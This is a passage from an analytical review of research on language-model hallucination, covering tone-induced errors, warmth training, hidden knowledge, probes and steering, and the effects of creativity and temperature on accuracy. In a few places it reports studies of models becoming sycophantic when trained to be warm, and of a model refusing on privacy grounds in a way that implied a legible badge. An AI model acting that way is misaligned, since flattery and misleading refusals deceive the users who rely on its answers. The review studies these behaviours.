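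Hong and colleagues suggest that harsh language triggers the refusals that developers train into models for safety. This could explain MiniCPM-V's results, but the other two models improved at milder levels and did not keep improving as the language got harsher. A refusal can also mislead. In one example, the model replied to the level 5 prompt that it shouldn't disclose the name on the badge for privacy and security reasons. It didn't invent a name, but a user would conclude that the badge had a legible one.

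The jump between the first two prompts is also hard to attribute to tone. A model can correctly answer "No" to the first, but the second is a request for a name, which implies that there is one to read. Either the change in answer format or that implication could matter more than the more forceful tone.

The follow-up, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, used 800 pictures and nine open models. It added scenes that suggest an object without containing it, such as a speaker at a podium with no microphone. The share of fabricated answers changed as follows in four of the models:

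| Model | Mildest prompt | Strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 38.6% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.1% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 37.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Gemma's rate peaked at 13.5% at the middle level, so a test that compared only the mildest and strongest prompts would have missed this peak. A fifth model, InternVL2.5-8B, stayed between 14.1% and 14.6% whatever the prompt.

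For the pictures with missing objects, which make up a quarter of the set, the prompts differ in more than tone, although Jiang and colleagues describe tone as the only thing that varied. The level 4 prompt includes an instruction to choose "present" when uncertain, and the level 5 prompt includes one to choose "present" unless completely certain that the object is absent. A model that answers "present" may be following that instruction. Similarly, telling GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA changes how sure it has to be before it answers.

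Jiang and colleagues give Gemma's average over the five levels as 2.05%, but the rates they report for three of those levels would put it above 3% even if the other two were zero. Their results also include all 800 pictures, although their automated check found that only 717 clearly lacked the requested detail, so a few of the "fabrications" may have been correct readings.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to a chatbot answering factual questions. A model shown a blurred badge could in principle see that the answer is missing, but a model asked about an obscure engineer has to estimate what it knows, which may be harder. The models tested were also small, and the prompts were all in English. The shape of the curves is more useful, because it shows that an instruction can be harmless at one strength and harmful at another, and that the same wording can affect two models in opposite ways.

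### Models made warmer

Of these studies, the closest to a test of persona is about friendliness. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each with its original version on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

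The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, to 8.6 on the medical questions, with an average of 7.4. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so this is a large change. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average on plain questions.)

The gap depended on what else the user wrote:

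| Added to the question | Additional errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| nothing | 7.4 points |
| deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| sadness | 11.9 points |
| a false belief | 11.0 points |
| a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Any retraining might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

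The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 points to 7.0. The cold replies in the training data were concise as well as unemotional, and the models trained on them kept their accuracy, so brevity probably doesn't always reduce accuracy. It may do so mainly when the question contains a mistake that the model has to correct, as the satirical questions in Phare often did.

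Most of this evidence is about training rather than instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the instruction alone by giving three of the original models a system prompt that asked for warmth. Accuracy fell again, but by less, and not consistently across models and tests. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when the user also stated a false belief. Asking for warmth can therefore lower accuracy considerably without any retraining, though not reliably.

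The example of the little-known engineer doesn't explain these errors very well. The warm models got questions wrong that the originals had got right, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. (Whether a model still has the right answer when it gives a wrong one is a separate dispute.) Agreeing that the Earth is flat is also a different kind of error from inventing a docket number. The study shows that a demand about style can conflict with accuracy, but its test questions had short, checkable answers, which gave the models little room to add invented details.

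### A test of "creative and accurate"

None of these experiments asked for a text that was both creative and accurate. Phare asked for brevity, the image studies applied pressure, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth. An experiment could test the combination directly, and the problems above suggest how to design it.

The basic design has four prompts, each asking for a profile of the same person. One asks for nothing more, one asks for vivid writing, one asks for strict accuracy and one asks for both. Each should come in several phrasings, so that the quirks of one phrase don't decide the result. If F is the share of factual claims in a profile that are false or unsupported, the two quantities of interest are

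cost of vividness = F(vivid and accurate) − F(accurate)

protection from asking for accuracy = F(vivid) − F(vivid and accurate)

The conflict view predicts that asking for vivid prose raises the error rate. If adding "be accurate" to such a request barely lowers that rate, the instruction mainly reassures the user.

The choice of people matters as much as the wording. Some should be well documented, some obscure, and some invented by the experimenters, so that any specific claim about them is a fabrication. If the view is correct, a request for vivid prose will raise the error rate slightly for famous people and much more for obscure ones. It will also make the model less likely to reply that it doesn't recognize the invented people.

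The experimenters should also repeat the test with a page of true facts about each person in the prompt. If vividness then stops raising the share of false claims, the cause was missing facts. If it still raises the share, the style itself is making the model depart from the facts it was given, and looking things up would only partly solve the problem.

Vivid profiles will be longer, so a further prompt should ask for a plain profile of the same length. Otherwise a model that invents details because it has run out of true things to write would look like one that invents them for style. The judges also need a rule for decorative language. They should count "It was raining when she opened the bridge" as an unsupported claim if no source mentions the weather, but ignore "The bridge leaps across the valley" because it is a metaphor.

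The experiment doesn't need to be very large. Claims within a profile aren't independent, so the relevant sample size is the number of people. If the effect of asking for vividness on the error rate varied between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 200 people would be enough to detect an average increase of about 4 points with 80% probability. Most of the work would be checking the claims, because 200 people and five prompts make 1,000 profiles even with one phrasing of each prompt, and at 20 claims per profile that is 20,000 facts to look up. Using invented people would cut the work considerably, since there is nothing to look up about them.

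## Whether the model holds the right answer when it states a wrong one

The limited-text view predicts errors about facts that a model never learned. If competing instructions also cause errors, a model should sometimes give a wrong answer even though it has the right one, because something in the prompt favours the wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models seemed to do this, but retraining had changed their weights and may have removed some of the facts, so changing only the prompt is a cleaner test.

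Whether the model holds the right answer affects which remedy to choose. Looking up a fact can help a model that lacks it, but a model that already has the fact may only need a better prompt.

### Ways to test for knowledge

Researchers can't search a model's weights for a fact, so they rely on indirect tests. The simplest is to ask the same question several times. If the model gives the right answer every time, it presumably has it, but a model that never gives the right answer may still have it in a form that the question doesn't bring out.

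A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers record these numbers for many questions paired with right and wrong answers, then train the probe to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If the probe also works on questions it wasn't trained on, the activity must contain some information about which answers are right.

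Steering changes a model's internal activity while it is writing. Researchers calculate the average difference in activity between right and wrong answers, then shift the model's activity toward the pattern for right answers. This gives the model no new facts, so if a wrong answer becomes right, the model probably had the information already, though it could also have made a lucky guess.

### Errors on facts that models had answered correctly

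*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each model answered every question six times, once by always taking the most likely token and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The prompt began with three sample questions and answers. *HACK* counted a fact as known if all six answers exactly matched the reference answer, and as unknown if none did.

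By this test, the models held the right answer to 65–67% of the questions in TriviaQA and 31–35% of those in Natural Questions. Fewer than 6% of the questions had mixed results.

The models then answered the known questions again after various introductions. Some introductions resembled ordinary requests, and human raters judged them to be neutral. Others told the model to be completely accurate, or used the voice of a particular kind of person, such as a hesitant user who says "uh" and "kinda". The last group described an exam taken by Bob, the weaker of two students, who needs only a pass and gains more by guessing than by leaving a blank. It also contained deliberate typos. The table shows how often each model got a known question wrong:

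| Model and questions | Neutral | Told to be accurate | Persona | Weak student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma, Natural Questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama, Natural Questions | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral, Natural Questions | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% |

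For example, Llama normally answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear, but when instructed to be truthful and meticulously accurate, it answered "Arctic fox".

These results are good evidence that models make mistakes about facts they have learned, but much weaker evidence that competing demands cause those mistakes, because most of the errors also occur with neutral prompts. A persona or the exam story added at most 3.4 percentage points to the error rate. Telling the model to be accurate never lowered it, though some of the neutral prompts also asked for accuracy. Much of the effect looks like the general sensitivity to wording that Ganesh and colleagues found. Of the questions that a model knew the answer to but got wrong under at least one of two groups of prompts, it got only 29–47% wrong under both.

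The new prompts also contained one sample question instead of the original test's three, so some of the errors may come from having fewer examples. These were pretrained models rather than assistants, and a model that is good at continuing text should get some answers wrong when the text is a mediocre student's exam.

Luck is a less serious problem. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly has a better than even chance of getting it right on all six tries, so it will later miss some questions it was counted as knowing. But if many questions were like this, far more would have had mixed results.

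Exact matching could also inflate the figures by counting a correct answer as an error when it is worded differently. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 supposed hallucinations by hand and found one that was essentially correct. With such a small sample, the true share of correct answers counted as errors could be as high as about 13%, but most of the errors would still be real.

### Whether steering can recover the answer

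Simhi and colleagues used steering to check whether their known and unknown groups really differed. If E is the model's current activity, F the average activity for right answers and H the average for wrong ones, steering replaces E with

E′ = E + α(F − H)

where α sets the strength of the push. They applied this to 48 attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text, choosing those whose activity best separated right answers from wrong ones.

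On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of the errors on known facts and 5–7% of the errors on unknown facts. (The introduction to *HACK* gives the maximum as 22%, but the highest figure in the results is 21.2%.) The gap appeared in all three models and with every group of prompts, so the two kinds of error seem to differ. Even so, steering left most errors on known facts uncorrected.

The gap may also have a simpler explanation. A model that normally answers "polar bear" might return to that answer after almost any disturbance, whereas a model that has never given the right answer has no earlier right answer to return to. Applying a random disturbance of the same strength would help test this explanation.

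### Confident errors

A model might get a known fact wrong because it was uncertain between two answers. To find out how often this happened, Simhi and colleagues measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how much the answer's meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

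Depending on the model, the question set and the measure, 9–43% of the errors were above the threshold. This is a share of the errors on known facts, not of all errors or all answers. For example, Mistral got 4.9% of known TriviaQA questions wrong with neutral prompts, and by the first-token measure about 18% of such errors were confident. That is roughly 0.9% of the questions it knew. On Natural Questions the equivalent figure is about 3.6%. (Both are approximate, because the confidence tests used a larger set of neutral prompts.)

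Some confident errors are inevitable because no measure of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Simhi and colleagues argue that these errors are more than noise because the same ones recur. On Natural Questions, the confident errors under different groups of neutral prompts overlapped by 26–41% on the first-token measure, compared with 5–14% for equally large random samples of errors. The higher overlap is partly to be expected, because any confident answer, right or wrong, should change less when the wording changes.

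Whatever their cause, these errors limit how much a system can gain by abstaining when its confidence is low. Neither more parameters nor instruction training removed them. Gemma-2-27B was about as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version. About 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the pretrained Mistral model, and at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions.

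### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

*HACK* counts a fact as unknown if the model never produces it in six attempts. But *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can contain information about a right answer yet fail to give that answer in 1,000 attempts.

They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question q, let Ω be the set of all pairs that combine a right answer a with a plausible wrong answer b, and let S be some way of scoring answers. Then

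K = (number of pairs in Ω with S(q, a) > S(q, b)) ÷ (number of pairs in Ω)

The model has what they call hidden knowledge if K is higher when S comes from the model's internal activity than when S comes from any of its output probabilities.

One of their examples asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

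| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so its K is 1.

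In *To Know or Not To Know?*, Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024) found that models chose the right meaning of ambiguous names 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% of the time when the prompt gave few clues.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on roughly 1,700 questions, each about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. For every model and question type, the probe had a higher average K than any score based on output probabilities. The relative difference averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

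The best output score came from showing the model an answer and asking whether it was true. These models are therefore better at recognising a right answer than at producing one, even when measured without a probe.

On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't given it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also assigned the right answer a probability below 1% and never expressed it in different wording. *HACK* would probably classify these facts as unknown.

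Gekhman and colleagues describe such an answer as perfectly known, which seems too strong. Ranking first means only that the other candidates scored worse. In the Volvo example, the probe gave the right answer a score of 0.465, which rates even that answer as slightly more likely to be wrong than right. A probe might also rank some answers correctly because the right name belongs to a real person and the alternatives are garbled, without any information about who married whom.

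### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

Both *HACK* and *Inside-Out* examine whether a model has a fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a mechanism by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, can detect that it lacks one. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how they affected each other.

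If the model only has to continue the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known sportsman, but the name of a sport is the most likely continuation. When the model acts as an assistant and a user asks which sport Batkin plays, it declines to answer. Anthropic found that the model declines by default, because a pathway that leads to "I can't answer" is active unless something suppresses it. A feature for familiar people and things suppresses it when the user asks about, say, the basketball player Michael Jordan.

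To test this account, Anthropic activated the features for known answers during a question about Batkin. The model then answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any interference if the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When the user asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Suppressing the familiar-name features eventually made the model decline to name a paper by Karpathy too.

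Ferrando (2024) and three co-authors found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. By changing these signals, they could make a model refuse questions about things it knew.

This mechanism helps explain why a model that lacks a fact sometimes makes one up and sometimes declines to answer. The singleton rate depends on how often a fact appears in the training text, whereas the decision to answer seems to depend partly on how familiar the subject is. The riskiest questions may therefore be obscure ones about fairly well-known people. A request for vivid detail might also help suppress the default refusal, which would connect the mechanism to conflicting instructions, but these experiments didn't test that.

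Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the method. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the model's ordinary activity, and some didn't work as expected. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan.

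### How much depends on the definition of knowledge

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a much looser test than *HACK*. When a model gets a question wrong, they reword the question, vary the instructions and change the temperature, without adding hints. They then sort the error into one of three groups:

- a semantic illusion, if any version produces the right answer
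- a confabulation, if every version produces a wrong answer and the model never expresses doubt
- expressed uncertainty, if no version produces the right answer but the model expresses doubt at least once

The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues don't count expressed uncertainty as hallucination.

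In tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. On this definition, most errors happen even though the model holds the right answer.

*HACK* suggests that errors despite knowledge make up a much lower share. Its figures for Llama-3.1-8B with neutral prompts imply about 825 errors on known TriviaQA facts and 7,356 questions that the model never got right, so errors despite knowledge are only about 10% of the total. The share for Natural Questions is 5%. Even if every question with mixed results counted as an error despite knowledge, the TriviaQA figure would rise only to about 18%. The two papers used different questions and prompts, but much of the gap probably comes from what each counts as knowledge.

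The looser test counts a lucky guess as knowledge. A model with a 3% chance of guessing an answer will get it right at least once in ten independent attempts about 26% of the time. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma gave the right answer under only 17% of 30 rewordings, and Llama under 13%. Some of these correct answers may be facts the model recalls with difficulty, and others may be guesses.

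The strict test, by contrast, underestimates what the model knows. It treats a fact as unknown if the model never gives it in response to one prompt, even if a differently worded prompt would elicit it. It also requires an exact match, so it counts a fact as unknown when the model always gives a right answer in different words from the reference. The true share of errors that these models make despite knowing the right answer could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

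Kim and colleagues found that sorting errors this way predicts which ones existing methods can fix, although the methods received only the original question. Seven methods based on estimating uncertainty corrected, on average, 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. The split is useful in practice, but these results don't prove that it separates knowledge from ignorance, because, as with steering, an unstable answer is easier to change whether the model remembers the right alternative or guesses it.

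When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Even when no rewording produced the right answer, the models could usually express doubt under at least one version of the prompt. But the figures don't show how often the instruction makes a model doubt an answer it would have got right, because an error counts as a semantic illusion if the model gives even one right answer, no matter how often it also expressed doubt.

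Few researchers check whether a model that states a wrong answer holds the right one. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination. About 14 concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and about ten of those had not tried rewording the question first.

### Whether a model can use what a probe reads

A probe can find information that doesn't affect the model's answer. Researchers also train the probe with labels that mark the right answers, and the model doesn't have those labels when a user asks a question.

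In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, which raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. Most of that potential gain was lost because the model never produced the answers that the probe would have chosen. Gemma had the most hidden knowledge by their measure, yet its accuracy improved the least, from 22.7% to 23.7%.

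Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared probes with ordinary prompts in 21 open models. In the prompt version, they asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, then asked again after a list of 100 statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. The models often rejected more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. A model that accepts a fact in one context may therefore not rely on it in another.

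Dies and colleagues changed the labels used to train their probe but not the model activity it read, so their experiment doesn't show whether the fact was still readable when the model rejected it. To find out, someone would have to apply the original probe to the model's activity while the misleading list was in the prompt.

Steering is better evidence than the probe that a model can use the right answer it holds, because steering changes the answer the model gives. But it corrected at most about a fifth of the errors on known facts and, like the probe, relied on labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

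Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Larger models store more facts, so fewer of their errors should come from missing knowledge. Errors made when the model holds the right answer could then become a larger share of the total, even if there are fewer of them. Models that write out their working might also recover some answers that they would miss in a short reply. Outsiders could at least run the tests that repeat and reword questions on commercial models, because those tests need no access to a model's internal activity.

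Simhi and colleagues call a model's errors on facts it knows "dishonest", a term from earlier work for answers that don't match a model's internal "beliefs". But nothing in *HACK* suggests that Llama was trying to deceive anyone about Greenland's national animal. Its answer changed with the wording of the prompt, and an instruction to tell the truth was enough to change it.

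## Whether creativity and accuracy can be had together

A model might fail to write a profile that is both vivid and accurate even if it has learned the facts. Some researchers argue that whatever makes a model more creative also makes it less accurate. Others reply that creative writing need not contain false claims, so a model could in principle be both creative and accurate.

### The argument that one costs the other

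Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, write the trade-off as an equation. A(θ) is the accuracy of a model with weights θ, C(θ) is its creativity (its diversity, novelty or originality), and κ is its total capacity:

A(θ) + α × C(θ) = κ

The weight α sets how much accuracy the model loses for each unit of creativity it gains. If κ is 1 and α is 0.5, raising creativity from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers accuracy from 0.9 to 0.7.

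Mohsin and colleagues assume this equation without proving it. Their paper contains several theorems about hallucination, but they introduce the equation as something a natural framework "posits". Because the equation fixes the total, more of one has to mean less of the other, so the equation can't be evidence that a trade-off exists.

The paper's use of α is also confusing. In the equation, α is the rate at which accuracy falls as creativity rises, but the paper also describes it as a requirement of the task, low for medical advice and high for fiction. Taken literally, this would mean that added creativity reduces accuracy more in fiction than in medicine, which is surely not the intended meaning.

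The claim that A + αC cannot exceed κ would be easier to defend. Only a model at the limit would then have to trade accuracy for creativity. In the example above, a model with an accuracy of 0.6 and a creativity of 0.2 would total 0.7, so it could still improve on both.

The informal version of the argument is more persuasive. To produce original text, a model has to pick less likely tokens, and in a factual sentence those are often wrong. Mohsin and colleagues also repeat a stronger claim, that improvisation requires hallucination, because a model that only reproduced its training text would never write anything new. But new text need not be false. Das and Srivastava's proof that innovation leads to hallucination concerns statements that are true or false, so it doesn't apply to a new metaphor for a bridge.

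### Invention that nobody takes for fact

The opposing case follows from the definition of hallucination, which excludes invention that a text doesn't present as fact, as in a ghost story. Factual writing also leaves plenty of room for creativity, because accuracy restricts only what the writer asserts. The writer of the engineer's profile can still choose where to begin, what to compare the bridge to and which of the known facts to dwell on.

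*The Promethean Dilemma of AI at the Intersection of Hallucination and Creativity*, a column in Communications of the ACM, argues that even a model that never hallucinated could be creative, though its work would be predictable. It adds that the acceptable amount of invention depends on the task. A poem has no single correct version, while a program can be as unusual as its author likes as long as it passes its tests.

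Other researchers see hallucination as a source of creativity. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective*, compare it to Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which people first dismissed as an error, and to Alexander Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin.

The comparisons with Copernicus and Fleming don't work very well. Copernicus had reasons for his theory, and his critics were wrong about the Earth. Fleming's discovery began with an accident, but he noticed what the mould did to the bacteria, and others turned it into a medicine. *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a better example, "hallucinated" proteins. Some of them had stable structures when researchers tested them. An untested design is a hallucination only if the model presents it as working.

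Yang and colleagues divide hallucinations into "intelligent" and "defective" ones. They gave six models 100 open-ended tasks from ten scientific fields, and language models scored the replies from 1 to 5. A reply counts as an intelligent hallucination if it scores at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. A defective one contains factual or logical errors and has no innovative or practical merit. They report that reducing defective hallucinations does not necessarily make replies less innovative.

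However, an original and entirely accurate proposal would qualify as an intelligent hallucination, because the scores don't require anything in the reply to be false. The finding therefore suggests that models can produce good ideas without making more errors, but it doesn't show that the errors are useful.

### What temperature does to facts and to style

The usual way to make output more varied is to raise the temperature. Suppose three tokens could come next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Temperature changes them as follows:

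| Temperature | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

If the tokens are verbs for what the bridge does across the valley, such as "leaps", "stretches" and "sweeps", a higher temperature adds variety and costs nothing. If they are the year the bridge opened, at most one is right. The chance of a wrong year then depends on which one it is:

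| Right year | Temperature 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first | 0% | 34% | 50% | 58% |
| the second | 100% | 76% | 70% | 68% |
| the third | 100% | 89% | 80% | 74% |
| none of them | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At temperature 0, the model gives the most likely year every time, even if that year is wrong. For this reason, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on hallucination in industrial settings, doesn't treat temperature as a way to reduce hallucination.

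Low temperature does help on average if the model is well calibrated. The first year would then be right half the time, the second 30% of the time and the third 20%. Over many such questions, the error rate would be 64% at temperature 2, 62% at 1 and 50% at 0, which is the lowest rate any temperature can give.

The effect is larger in long texts. Suppose a profile contains 20 facts, and for each the model assigns a 95% probability to the right token and 5% to a wrong one. The chance that all 20 are right is 100% at temperature 0, about 95% at 0.5, 36% at 1 and 2% at 2. A high temperature can therefore introduce errors into a text even when the model strongly favors the right token for every fact.

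Mohsin and colleagues point out that a model may be uncertain either because it lacks a fact or because many continuations would do, and that a fixed temperature treats both cases the same way. Some of the apparent conflict between creativity and accuracy therefore comes from using the same temperature to choose a verb and to give a date.

### Temperature and factual errors in practice

In the largest recent test, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A program generated the documents from a database, so the right answers were known in advance. Some questions asked about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer to them was made up.

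Models also made up answers at temperature 0. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.5 made up answers to under 2% of these questions and DeepSeek V3 to about 29%. Changing the temperature typically changed a model's overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while the best and worst models were more than 70 points apart.

Roig compared four temperature settings across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of them, but one of the higher temperatures gave the least fabrication in 53%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. The evidence for this is weak, because three of the four settings were above zero, and one of those three should have the least fabrication at least half the time even if temperature made no difference.

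The effect of temperature may still differ between models. Raising it adds fabrications when a model's most likely reply is to decline, but gives the model some chance of declining when its most likely reply is an invented answer. With long documents, models also got stuck generating endless text up to 48 times as often at temperature 0 as at temperature 1.

Other studies mostly found small effects:

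- *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures of 0 and 1 in four recent open models on 1,094 questions. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model.
- *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) had models answer from a supplied text. Most models' scores changed by only 0.01 or 0.02 between temperatures of 0 and 1, but on one set of questions Falcon-7B's fell from 0.60 to 0.47.
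- In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents. The average number of detected hallucinations fell from 2.48 at temperature 0 to 1.80 at temperature 1, but the counts varied so much between documents that this could easily be chance.

*From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) is the main exception. Accuracy fell as temperature rose in every model tested, and small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases. But the test used only questions that each model had already answered correctly. This excluded the questions where a higher temperature could help, so accuracy was almost bound to fall. The result shows how easily randomness makes a small model miss questions it can otherwise answer, not its overall error rate.

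### Temperature and novelty

The benefits of a higher temperature are harder to measure, because researchers disagree about how to measure creativity. Most agree that a creative product is both novel and useful. Psychologists distinguish divergent thinking, which produces many different ideas, from convergent thinking, which finds one that fits the problem. Classic tests of divergent thinking count a person's ideas and score how unusual, varied and detailed they are.

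A simpler test asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible and uses software to measure how far apart their meanings are. Random words from a dictionary would score well, so the test measures novelty but not usefulness. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) gave models this test and a variant at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. The models' rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between temperatures. On these tests at least, the choice of model matters more than the temperature.

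When novelty is scored together with quality, raising the temperature improves the score only up to a point. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) tested OLMo-7B on stories, poems and practical problems at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. The score rose at first, as the model used more phrases that were rare in its training text, then fell as the writing got worse. The best temperature depended on the task.

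*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) scored novelty and appropriateness separately and found that the trade-off between them looked stricter at high temperature, where 12.6% of GPT-4's answers were invalid. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no visible link between temperature and convergent creativity.

Changing how the software picks tokens may avoid some of this loss. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps just enough of the most likely tokens for their probabilities to add up to at least p. If p is 0.7, it drops the third token in the example above and leaves the other two at 0.625 and 0.375. *Top-H Decoding* (2025) reports that at high temperatures, stories still became less coherent under top-p, but stayed coherent and became more creative under its own method. Language models judged the stories, and coherence is not the same as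 factual accuracy.

He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, measured creativity and hallucination in the same set of answers. They asked four Llama models each question 50 times, using only questions with at least three accepted answers. They defined hallucination as the share of wrong answers and creativity as the number of right answers that differed in meaning. In Llama 3 8B, both measures rose as the temperature went from 0.6 to 1. The researchers conclude that creativity always comes with hallucination.

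This is a very narrow kind of creativity. Many of the accepted answers in TriviaQA, one of the two sources, are different names for the same thing, so a model could score well by answering "Mark Twain" sometimes and "Samuel Clemens" at other times. More random sampling also produces a wider range of answers, both right and wrong. The result confirms that raising the temperature can increase variety and error together, but it doesn't show that every way of increasing creativity also increases error.

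### Whether reducing hallucination reduces creativity

If creativity depends on hallucination, methods that reduce hallucination should make models less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) expected this and tested three methods in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*: Chain of Verification, in which the model questions and revises its own draft; retrieval; and DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers), which changes how the model computes its token probabilities.

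They used a coding test and a story test. The coding test, NeoCoder, has 199 competitive programming problems, with up to five constraints that forbid particular techniques. It measures divergent creativity as the share of a solution's techniques that appear in none of about 30 human solutions, so a program that uses five techniques, one of them new, scores 20%. Convergent creativity is the share of programs that pass every test and obey the constraints.

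The story test, CS4, has 50 writing instructions, each with 7 to 39 constraints. GPT-4 writes a first story, and the tested model revises it to meet the constraints. The convergent creativity score is the story's coherence multiplied by the share of constraints it meets. The divergent creativity score measures how rarely the story repeats short sequences of words.

Five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters took the coding test, and three of them took the story test. Banerjee and colleagues averaged three runs of each at temperature 1. Divergent creativity changed by roughly these percentages compared with the same model without the method:

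| Model and test | Chain of Verification | DoLa | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, coding | up to +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% | −3% to +1.5% |
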